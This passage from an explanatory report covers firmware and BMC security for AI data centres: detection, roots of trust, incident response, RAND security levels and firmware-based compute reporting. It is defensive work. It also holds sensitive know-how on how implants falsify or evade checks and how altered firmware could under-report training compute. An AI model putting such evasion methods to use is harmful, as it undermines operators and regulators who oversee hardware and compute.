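CHIPSEC, an open-source tool that Intel started, has this weakness too. It can copy the flash and compare the programs in it with a list from a clean image, but its main use is to check whether the firmware has locked the flash chip and SMM properly. A failed check means that an attacker could get in, but it doesn't show whether one has. CHIPSEC's developers also advise against installing it on production systems, because its driver gives programs direct access to the hardware, but an operator could run it on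 a server taken out of service.

On some servers, the BMC can read the motherboard's flash while the main processor is off. A rootkit or SMM implant can't interfere with that read, but a compromised BMC could falsify the result, as iLOBleed falsified version numbers.

The most reliable copy of the firmware comes from an external programmer, a small device that a technician connects to the flash chip while the server is off, so no software on the server can change the result. But someone has to take the server out of service and open it, and the copy covers only one of its firmware chips. This method is practical for a suspicious server or a random sample, but not for checking thousands of servers every week.

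### Watching from outside the server

Some signs of an implant appear on equipment that the server doesn't control. Most of the known UEFI implants eventually contacted the attacker's server, and stealing a large model means moving hundreds of gigabytes. A network switch can record both, even if the server's kernel hides them. BMCs are easier to monitor because they should communicate with only a few machines. But if the monitoring software runs on the server's own DPU, an attacker who controls the DPU can hide traffic from it. An implant can also evade network monitoring by sending no traffic for months or by sending data through a service the cluster already uses.

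Power monitoring is less useful. It might reveal GPUs working when they should be idle, but it would probably miss an implant in a BMC, which uses a few watts in a server that uses many kilowatts. The operator should take readings from the rack's power equipment, since the server's own readings normally come through the BMC and an implant there could falsify them.

| Method | Which compromised layer could falsify the result | What it can miss |
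|---|---|---|
| TPM attestation | The first measuring code | Unmeasured components, changes made after measurement |
| GPU or network card attestation | The device's own permanent code | Attacks on the device's memory while it runs |
| Reading flash from the operating system, including with CHIPSEC | The kernel, and possibly SMM | Implants in the BMC and other devices |
| Reading flash through the BMC | The BMC | Implants in other devices |
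| External programmer | None on the server | Anything stored outside that chip |
| Network monitoring at the switch | The switch | Silent implants, or traffic that looks normal |
| Power monitoring at the rack | The rack's power equipment | Implants that use little power |

The best checks to combine are ones that an attacker would have to falsify from different layers. TPM attestation and a flash copy made through the BMC are fairly independent on most servers, so an attacker would usually have to control both the early firmware and the BMC to falsify both. Two checks that rely on the same kernel add much less, as is also true when comparing process lists.

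### Fifty false alarms for one implant

Suppose one of an operator's 10,000 servers has an implant. The operator's attestation system always catches the implant, but it also reports a mismatch on 0.5% of the clean servers.

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50

chance that an alarm is the implant = 1 ÷ (1 + 50) ≈ 2%

A check that correctly clears 99.5% of clean servers therefore produces about 50 false alarms for each true one. If an engineer needs four hours to investigate each alarm, all 51 will take about five working weeks. The engineer may well stop looking carefully after dismissing the first 30.

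Harmless mismatches happen on AI servers. NVIDIA warns that some of its Hopper GPUs can fail attestation after a repair that permanently turns off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and older drivers don't recognise the new values as legitimate. Installing a newer driver fixes this. Firmware updates also cause mismatches if the operator installs them before updating the reference values.

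The operator can reduce the number of false alarms by sorting alarms by cause. For example, 30 of the 50 servers might show the same new hash after a planned update, and 15 might have a repaired GPU and an old driver. If the operator can confirm both explanations, only five remain. The operator should still check that the update's hash matches the manufacturer's and that each repair took place, because an attacker could time an implant to coincide with maintenance.

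A second check also helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the operator compares the flash contents of all 51 servers with the manufacturer's image, and this comparison wrongly flags 2% of clean servers. That should leave about one false alarm alongside the real implant. But if both checks use the same out-of-date reference files, they will flag the same healthy servers, and the second will add very little.

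An operator with many identical servers can also compare their firmware hashes, without the manufacturer's help. This fails if the attacker has compromised all or most of the servers, for example through the system that distributes firmware updates. The compromised servers would then have matching hashes, and any that missed the malicious update would look like the ones that had been tampered with.

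## How can such compromises be prevented and removed?

Firmware implants can be hard to remove because the infected firmware may control the ordinary update process. Manufacturers have to build most of the features needed for a clean-up into the server before they sell it. The US standards institute NIST published the final version of its guidelines for this, SP 800-193, in May 2018. Under the guidelines, a server should protect its firmware, detect changes to it and recover from them. Private companies don't have to follow the guidelines, but buyers can use them to compare servers.

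### What the three duties require

Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, the public draft, covers BMCs, network cards, drives and GPUs as well as the motherboard firmware.

| Duty | What the device must do | An attack it should stop or undo |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Accept only signed updates, refuse old versions with known flaws, and keep other software from writing to the flash | LoJax, which wrote to a badly protected flash chip |
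| Detect | Check the firmware before running it, using code that an attack on the firmware can't alter | A replaced first block that sends false hashes to the TPM |
| Recover | Get a genuine copy that the attacker can't change, and restore it | iLOBleed, which faked the update that should have removed it |

The duties also apply to important settings. A device should check that a new setting is well formed before saving it, keep a protected backup of its settings and be able to return to factory defaults.

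The draft lets someone physically at the machine install firmware without the usual signature check, for example to repair a server that no longer starts. Using a remote console doesn't count as physical presence, because otherwise an attacker who had taken over a BMC could use its console to pose as an on-site technician.

Some of the requirements conflict. An operator may want to go back to an older version after a bad update, but an attacker could do the same to bring back a flaw. Permanent code is very hard to attack, but nobody can fix its bugs, which is why AMD can't remove the MilanLaunchy flaw from Milan processors.

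"Compliant with SP 800-193" can mean several things. AMI explains that a "protected" server meets the protection rules but may be unable to repair itself. A "recoverable" server can detect damage and repair it, and only a "resilient" one meets all the rules. Buyers should ask which grade a supplier means and which devices that grade covers.

### Chips that check the firmware first

Intel Boot Guard and AMD Platform Secure Boot check firmware from inside the processor. *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations* notes that checks in processor microcode cover only a limited area, so many customers choose a separate chip.

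Google's chip is named Titan. It sits between a processor and the flash chip that holds the processor's firmware. Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes a start-up that goes roughly like this:

1. Titan holds the main processor in reset, so the processor can't run anything.
2. Titan runs its own permanent code, tests its memory and loads its own verified firmware.
3. It reads and checks every byte of the processor's boot firmware.
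4. If the firmware passes, Titan releases the processor.

Google can pair a Titan chip with a BMC or an AI accelerator in the same way. The chip can also refuse firmware versions that Google has revoked, so an attacker can't reinstall one to bring back a flaw.

AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a server in which separate cards handle storage, networking and management, while customers' software runs on the main board. One card, the Nitro Controller, starts first and checks its own software. If that software has changed, the card can't decrypt the data it needs to continue, and AWS takes the server out of service. Otherwise, the card checks the UEFI, BMC and other firmware while a second chip, the Nitro Security Chip, holds the CPUs and BMC in reset.

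The Nitro Security Chip keeps working after start-up. It stops the main processors from updating firmware, even when a bare-metal customer has administrator rights. That should prevent a repeat of Cloudborne, where a change to a BMC survived from one rental to the next. The chip also sits on the fast connection between the BMC and the CPU, so AWS can block a compromised BMC from using that connection.

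Microsoft's Project Cerberus also puts a chip between the flash and the processor that compares the firmware with a signed list of approved versions. TianoCore's *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (2021) includes diagrams of how Cerberus handles recovery and updates. Google contributes to OpenTitan, an open-source design for this kind of chip, and uses it for Titan (Google, 2024).

Caliptra is built into the processor or GPU. It measures the chip's firmware and settings, then signs a report with a key that the hardware protects. Google uses it alongside Titan because an attacker with physical access could tamper with the wiring between a separate chip and the flash. A circuit inside the processor would be much harder to reach.

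| Root of trust | What it checks | What the owner still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Titan | Boot firmware for a CPU, BMC or accelerator | Google's signing keys, Titan's own code, and the wiring |
| Nitro | UEFI, BMC and other system firmware | Amazon's cards, their firmware, and the staff who maintain them |
| Cerberus | Boot firmware, against a signed list | Whoever signs the list, and the wiring |
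| OpenTitan | Depends on the product that uses it | The chip's factory and the firmware loaded onto it |
| Caliptra | Firmware and settings of the chip that contains it | The chip's manufacturer and Caliptra's permanent code |

These chips verify that firmware is genuine, but genuine firmware can have bugs. An attack through the EDK II network-boot flaw or a malicious boot logo would get past a start-up check. The roots of trust can also have flaws, such as the one Anthropic's project found in Caliptra.

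Google's and Amazon's clouds come with Titan and Nitro, but buyers of standard servers depend on the root of trust that the manufacturer fits. Some roots of trust check only part of the firmware, as on the Supermicro board that Binarly tested. An open specification might eventually make such chips easier to compare. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* builds on SP 800-193, but in June 2026 its sections on how the chip and connected devices should recover still contained only "TBD".

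### Priorities for standard servers

Most of the useful measures don't require special hardware. Those near the top of the table are generally more urgent.

| Measure | Attacks it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the BMC network | Remote use of the MegaRAC login bypass, password guessing through IPMI | Someone with root on a server, who can reach its BMC from inside |
| Update BMC and UEFI firmware | Supermicro's signature flaws, Sinkclose, the Gigabyte SMM flaws | Unknown flaws, and models without updates |
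| Turn off network boot or isolate its network | The EDK II flaw, fake boot servers | An attacker on the machine that distributes system images |
| Apply Secure Boot revocations | The 11 old shims, BlackLotus's old boot programs | Vulnerable programs that nobody has revoked |
| Remove unneeded signed tools and the certificates that allow them | UEFI shells, and old programs from other vendors | Flaws in the firmware itself |
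| Require firmware inventories | None directly, but they show which servers need a fix | Components the supplier leaves out |

#### The BMC and provisioning networks

BMC isolation comes first because attackers have already broken into BMCs and operators can isolate them without waiting for a manufacturer. It also helps against flaws that nobody has published yet. In September 2026, for example, Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software that let an attacker bypass the login.

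Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* summarizes joint guidance from CISA (2023) and the NSA. The agencies advise operators to put BMCs on their own virtual network, limit which machines can reach them, replace default passwords and check for updates monthly or quarterly. They also recommend securing unused BMCs, because someone may connect one by accident.

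A quarterly check is too slow for the worst flaws. CISA, for example, gave federal agencies three weeks to deal with the MegaRAC flaw. Operators should also restrict the connection between the BMC and the server's own operating system, especially on bare-metal servers.

One large operator, Cloudflare, has a separate management network in each data centre, which administrators reach through controlled gateways. It disables the default BMC accounts, records all BMC activity and limits the commands that programs on the server can send to the BMC. When Cloudflare learned of a flaw in some of its servers, it had to check the firmware versions individually because only some already had the fix.

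BMCs often fall between the security team and the team that runs the hardware. InfoQ recommends making someone clearly responsible for them.

The operator should similarly protect the network that servers boot from by allowing only the servers and the machines that distribute system images onto it. Customers' workloads shouldn't be able to send anything to this network.

#### Secure Boot

Operators should check Secure Boot when a new server arrives. NSA recommends confirming that it is enforcing its rules, that the platform key belongs to the manufacturer, and that no test certificates remain. A TPM or disk encryption can work without Secure Boot, although some administrators assume that having either means Secure Boot is on.

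If the Secure Boot settings are wrong, NSA first suggests restoring the factory certificates. That won't help a server with PKfail, which needs new firmware because the leaked test key may be its factory setting. Restoring factory settings can also bring back an old revocation list (dbx), so the operator should apply the latest revocations afterwards.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Releases Guide to Mitigate BlackLotus Bootkit Infections* reports that the NSA suggested removing Microsoft's Windows certificate from Linux machines to protect them from BlackLotus. This works well for GPU servers that never run Windows, because it blocks all the old Windows boot programs at once.

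Deleting a signed tool from a server's disk gives little protection until dbx, the Secure Boot revocation list, blocks the tool. Gigabyte told CERT/CC that it would remove one such tool from its update packages, but removing it won't affect copies already in circulation. For UEFI shells inside the firmware, CERT/CC advises installing the manufacturer's fix and watching for unexpected changes to the boot entries.

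#### Firmware inventories

A supplier's inventory should list every updatable device in the server, its current firmware version and the third-party code in that firmware. The list of third-party code is often called a software bill of materials. When TianoCore disclosed the network-boot flaw, an operator with such an inventory could have searched it for the vulnerable driver instead of waiting for each manufacturer to reply.

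Those replies can take months. CERT/CC asked 22 organisations about the built-in UEFI shell flaw, most of them in April 2026. When it published the flaw in September, it still listed the status of 16 as unknown, including Dell, HPE and Supermicro. Buyers can probably best demand faster answers in the purchase contract, since they have more influence before paying.

### A rented server fails attestation

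Suppose a provider rents out bare-metal servers with eight GPUs each. A customer returns a server after three weeks. When the provider restarts it, the TPM's register for motherboard firmware has an unexpected value. The event log lists a driver that isn't in the manufacturer's reference values, and nobody had planned an update. The GPUs pass their own checks.

The provider shouldn't rent the server out again until it can explain the driver. This doesn't look like an ordinary false alarm, so the provider treats it as an attack.

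#### Isolate it and save the evidence

The provider first disconnects the server's data ports at the switch, then moves the server's BMC to a network with nothing else on it. Otherwise, the BMC could keep attacking other BMCs even after the operating system shuts down.

Before cutting the power, staff should save the signed TPM quote, the event log, the switch's traffic records and the BMC's logs, since anything stored only in the BMC's memory will be lost. A compromised BMC could have falsified its logs.

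A technician then unplugs the power cables and copies the UEFI and BMC flash chips with an external programmer, reading each chip twice and comparing the hashes to catch errors from a bad connection. The copies have to be made before any repair because, as Regenscheid warns, rewriting firmware can destroy evidence of the attack.

Someone other than the customer may have installed the driver after stealing the customer's password or breaking in through the BMC. If the server passed the same check before this rental, the driver was probably installed during those three weeks. If nobody ran the check then, earlier customers may have been affected too.

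#### Change the secrets

The provider should assume that the attacker copied every password and key the server or its BMC has held since the last clean check, and should replace them. These include BMC passwords, credentials for the system that installs servers, and keys for shared storage. A BMC password that works on the whole fleet is the most urgent to replace. Staff should make the changes from a machine they trust and keep the new secrets off the suspect server.

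The provider should tell the customer quickly so they can change their own passwords and other secrets. If the customer had a model on the server, its weights may have been stolen, and changing passwords won't undo that. The provider should also check the other servers this customer rented and any that the suspect BMC could reach.

#### Rewrite the firmware

The technician should rewrite the UEFI and BMC chips while the power is off. If the server were running, an infected BMC might alter a clean UEFI chip, as in NVIDIA's tests, or an infected operating system might rewrite a clean BMC.

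The firmware image has to come from the manufacturer, through a machine that the attacker hasn't compromised. An ordinary update file may not contain everything on the chip, so the provider may have to ask for a complete image and then add the board's serial number and network addresses. The provider should check old settings before restoring them, since they can contain a payload.

The new firmware should also be a version without the flaw that let the attacker in. If the provider restores the vulnerable version, the attacker can repeat the attack. Regenscheid warns that an automatic recovery system can get stuck in a cycle of attack and recovery.

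Some servers can repair themselves from an independent root of trust. Google's latest boards can rebuild the whole machine from one working Titan chip. If the root of trust is sound, this is much faster than sending a technician to each server.

GPUs, network cards and drives are harder to clean, because technicians often can't reach their flash memory with a simple programmer, and an infected device may report a successful update without installing it. The provider can use the manufacturer's recovery method, if there is one, or replace the part. Drives are cheap enough to replace on suspicion alone.

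#### Check it again

Before turning the server on, the technician reads back the contents of both chips and compares them with the images. The server then starts on the isolated network and goes through attestation for the motherboard, GPUs and network cards. The reference values should come from the manufacturers, not from the provider's earlier records.

One pass isn't enough, because another device in the server could be carrying malware that rewrites the UEFI chip later. The provider should restart the server several times, leave it running for a few days and then check the flash again. If the driver has returned, something else in the machine reinstalled it.

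### When to scrap the hardware

The provider should retire any part that it can't reliably check or rewrite. It should also retire a part if the malware comes back after a proper clean-up, if the attacker has permanently changed the processor's security fuses, or if the manufacturer won't fix the flaw that let the attacker in.

Most cases will be less clear, and the decision then depends on cost. Replacement makes financial sense when:

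chance that an implant remains × loss if it does > cost of replacement

Suppose another theft would cost the provider and its customers $5 million. The prices below are invented.

| Part | Cost of replacement | Replace if the chance of a remaining implant is above |
|---|---|---|
| One drive | $1,000 | 0.02% |
| Motherboard and BMC | $15,000 | 0.3% |
| All eight GPUs | $300,000 | 6% |

Nobody can measure a 0.3% chance that an implant has survived a clean-up, so a cautious provider would replace the drives and probably the motherboard. It would keep the GPUs if they passed attestation, since no one has publicly reported an implant in a data-centre GPU. If the developer of a very valuable model put the loss from a surviving implant at $1 billion, replacing the GPUs would be worthwhile at a chance of just 0.03%.

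The provider could also move a suspect server to less sensitive work, but only on a separate network. It shouldn't sell suspect parts or keep them as spares. One of CosmicStrand's victims may have got the implant with a second-hand motherboard. The provider needs to physically destroy suspect drives, because infected firmware could report that it had erased a drive when it hadn't.

### What these measures cost

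The main routine cost of firmware updates is downtime. Updating the motherboard side of a DGX B300 takes nearly two hours, so updating 1,000 of these servers takes about 16,000 GPU-hours, or $48,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. This is small for a cluster of that size, but an update in the middle of a training run can cost more if the whole run has to stop. NSA and CISA suggest combining BMC updates with planned maintenance, which works well except in an emergency.

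Updates can also disable servers. If one update in 1,000 fails, an operator with 10,000 servers will have ten to repair. SP 800-193 calls for update code that can recover even if the power fails during an update, but some devices may not meet this requirement. Operators should try each update on a few servers first and then continue in batches. This also limits the damage from a malicious update. Google's list of threats includes an insider who permanently disables motherboards by sending them defective firmware.

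Automatic recovery would help after a mass attack of that kind. But it might erase the evidence before anyone sees it, so some operators will prefer a system that stops the server and waits for an administrator.

Manufacturers eventually stop fixing old products. When CERT/CC reported AMD's vulnerable UEFI shell, AMD declined to assign it a vulnerability number because the product no longer had security support. *New CISA guidance provides guardrails for end-of-support* (Higgins, 2026) describes a CISA directive that gives US federal agencies 24 months to list and retire unsupported devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls and routers. The directive doesn't cover servers, but GPU operators could sensibly follow the same approach. Retiring a working GPU server is expensive, so many operators will probably keep theirs. Any unsupported servers they keep should at least hold no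 sensitive models and have no network route to the newer machines.

Renting from a large cloud provider avoids much of this work and gives customers protections they can't easily buy. A small AI company is probably safer on a server with Titan or Nitro than on one it maintains badly itself. But the descriptions of those systems come from Google and Amazon, and customers can't inspect most of the hardware. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* cites outside audits and certifications, which are useful but don't let a customer check a particular server. Before signing with a smaller bare-metal provider, a customer should ask whether it checks or rewrites the BMC and UEFI firmware between rentals, and what it does with a server that fails the check.

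## How far do AI developers' security plans cover these layers?

A customer can ask a cloud provider how it handles firmware between rentals, but outsiders have a harder time finding out how an AI developer protects its own models. Much of the public discussion uses five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. RAND based the levels on interviews with about 30 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government.

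### RAND's five levels

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The table lists only the main ones that concern hardware and firmware.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Hardware and firmware measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Recent devices with a root of trust, such as a TPM |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Security updates on production systems within 21 days, including firmware and microcode |
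| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Critical updates within 7 days, reviewed hardware suppliers, no sharing of servers with other organisations |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Source-code audits for all hardware, confidential computing, physical limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier, mathematical proof that key components work correctly |

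RAND puts firmware updates near the bottom of the scale, among the basics, but the deadlines are tight. Suppose a developer has 10,000 servers and each update takes two hours, about as long as on the motherboard side of a DGX B300. To finish within SL3's seven days, the developer would need to keep this many servers out of service at any one time:

10,000 × 2 hours ÷ 168 hours ≈ 119

That is just over 1% of the fleet. It is manageable if the servers are answering users' requests, but a training run that uses all of them at once might have to stop.

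SL4 is much harder to reach. RAND called for source-code audits of all hardware and described network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap. Its experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, but RAND required the protected environment to resist physical attacks, which GPU versions did not do at the time, and to run only audited, signed code.

The later attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines support RAND's advice not to rely on one barrier. SL4 requires four independent layers of defence and SL5 requires eight, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

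One SL4 measure could work even if every server has an implant. RAND suggests using cables with limited capacity, so that the data leaving a protected site each year is only about 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. An attacker would need 20 years to copy the full weights, though a compressed copy would take less time. But 1.6 kilobytes is only about 400 tokens (pieces of words), fewer than a single busy AI server can produce each second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits were effective or practical.

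In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### The newer standards

The March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues turns SL5 into more specific requirements. Their task force wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The draft requires GPUs and other AI chips to reject any firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed, even if an attacker fully controls the host. Its reason is that the firmware implements all the chip's other protections, so an attacker who can change it can switch off memory isolation, attestation and encryption. Before accepting a delivery, buyers should test a sample of chips to check that the host can't read protected memory and that the chips refuse unsigned firmware. They also need to agree these features with the manufacturer before it finishes designing the chip.

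The draft's new firmware rules apply to AI chips. For boot checks on other components, the draft refers to existing government standards and each organisation's own policies. The new rules therefore don't cover the BMC, although attackers have already broken into BMCs.

NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers more of the server. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware integrity among the most significant for AI data centres, including threats to BMCs, UEFI, network cards, GPUs and storage controllers. They consider UEFI attacks feasible when an attacker rents a bare-metal server or takes over a BMC. The draft is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, and NIST plans to base later guidelines on it.

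RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about SL5 than the 2024 report. It says operators can use proven technology today to build sites that only run finished models, with one-way data links and mathematically verified components. Protecting such a site is a much narrower goal than protecting a whole AI company. The sites would have limited connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The parts may be ready, but the complete facility still needs detailed design and prototyping, which RAND urges interested organisations to start.

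Governments could turn standards like these into requirements. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes a standard that would start with current best practice and later cover state attackers. Governments could then make meeting it a condition for purchases and exports. The United States has no federal agency responsible for analysing new risks to data centres or leading the response to an attack on them, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem.

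### Promises, working systems and outside checks

Cloud providers and chip makers have described protections they already use or sell. It is harder to tell what AI developers have in place.

| Company | What it has published | In use? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Titan chips that check boot firmware, and fixes for its confidential virtual machines | Yes | Some firmware versions, through attestation reports, but not the Titan chip in a particular server |
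| Amazon | Nitro cards and chips that check and protect firmware | Yes | Audits and certifications, but not a particular server |
| NVIDIA | Signed GPU firmware, attestation and reference values | Yes, though operators have to turn on confidential computing | Each GPU's report, and limited outside testing of the H100 |
| Anthropic | A paper on running models confidentially | The paper's aims don't show what Anthropic itself uses | The reasoning, but not Anthropic's servers |

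Anthropic's paper covers the case where a model's owner, a user and a hosting company don't fully trust each other. The hosting company wants to show the other two that it can't see the weights or the user's data. In theory, it could compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but according to the paper this isn't yet practical for large models. The owner therefore still has to trust the hardware and firmware that run the model.

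Chip makers have also promised to look for flaws. Intel, for example, said in April 2026 that it would use an Anthropic model to scan system and embedded firmware (Manoharan, 2026, *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing*).

Anthropic's deputy head of security and OpenAI's head of security contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues thank them but say that this doesn't imply endorsement. The contributions also don't commit either company to the draft's firmware rules.

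Developers don't publish which of RAND's levels they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk by the draft's lead author. She said some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected this to become less common. From its second level (SL2) upwards, RAND requires developers to keep weights only on servers, so any developer that still kept them on researchers' machines would not meet that level.

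Outside assessments are also pessimistic. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report, based partly on insiders' accounts, that found neither data centres nor AI developers secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights. This is plausible, since RAND had found that nobody could reach SL5. However, the report doesn't show which developers check their firmware.

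### Can a chip reliably report its own work?

Some proposals for regulating AI depend heavily on firmware. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At present, regulators rely on developers to report their own totals, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out. One proposed alternative is to have AI chips count their operations. A simple version might work like this:

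1. Counters in the chip record how many operations it performs.
2. Firmware reads the counters and writes a report.
3. The chip signs the report.
4. An inspector checks the signature and adds up the totals from all the chips.

If someone has altered the firmware used in step 2, the chip may sign a false total with a valid signature. A DICE key changes with the firmware, so it would reveal replaced firmware, but not an attack on genuine firmware while it was running.

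Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 GPUs, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The time needed to reach the EU's threshold is:

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

If the firmware reports only half of the operations, the developer can train for 58 days before the reported total reaches the threshold. By then, the training run has used twice the threshold number of operations.

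A server's owner normally wants its attestation reports to be true, but inspectors also have to consider that the owner may be cheating. The owner has administrator rights, physical access and plenty of time. BadFuse, for example, lets operators forge reports on AMD's Milan processors.

NVIDIA's H100 has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because software can reach them through firmware interfaces and NVIDIA designed them for debugging. A stronger proposal is to put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case to monitor all data entering and leaving the AI chip. The processor would also need trustworthy firmware, and its designers suggest basing it on an open root of trust such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Developing tamper-resistant counters could take 18 months to four years, and getting them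 into enough data centres could take another four years.

Inspectors could also compare a chip's report with measurements taken outside the chip, such as the data centre's power use. These measurements wouldn't depend on the chip's firmware, and they might expose a cluster that ran at full power for 58 days but reported half the work. But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering, which is the standard nuclear inspectors already work to.

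### Should firmware wait?

Security teams have limited time and money, and people disagree about how much of it should go to firmware.

#### The case for dealing with other weaknesses first

Attackers have easier ways to get at a model's weights than by compromising firmware. RAND asked its experts how likely different attackers were to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. They roughly estimated that capable criminal groups had a 60–80% chance of getting closer to the weights by bribing someone or winning their cooperation, and that the most capable states had a chance above 80%. Firmware checks would not stop an employee who already has permission to copy the weights.

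Real break-ins, including those involving VoidLink, also tend to start with ordinary weaknesses. The break-in at LastPass, a password-manager company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. According to RAND, a fix had been available for more than two years.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some research ideas without any computer attack. Public reports of firmware implants, by contrast, are rare, and none involves an AI cluster.

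#### The case for starting now

States have paid for firmware implants before, and using one again costs much less than developing it. If a state spent $20 million on an implant for one server model and it worked on 10,000 identical machines, the development cost would be $2,000 per machine. RAND warns that defenders who look only at the full cost of developing an attack will underestimate states, because states reuse their tools.

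Persistence is also valuable to attackers when developers release new models every few months. Stolen weights will soon be out of date, but an implant could give the attacker access to the next model too. The attacker could also use the implant to sabotage training, which takes longer than copying weights.

The lack of public cases may be misleading. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't verify this. RAND also cites press reports that US spy agencies planned to place millions of physical and digital implants. It doesn't say how many of the attacks or planned implants involved firmware.

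#### What to do first

The evidence that attackers don't usually first get in through firmware is stronger than the evidence that states are using firmware attacks against AI developers. A developer with weights on laptops should fix that before paying for GPU firmware audits. But this doesn't justify delaying basic firmware work. Isolating BMCs and installing updates are fairly cheap, and RAND includes firmware updates in SL2, well below the level meant for state attackers.

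The most expensive measures need an early start because they take a long time to put in place. RAND generally advises developers to complete one security level before investing in the next, but makes an exception for slow measures if a developer needs to move up several levels within a few years. A developer that wants GPUs with stronger firmware protection by 2029 has to negotiate with manufacturers now, even if it is still working on basics such as password security.
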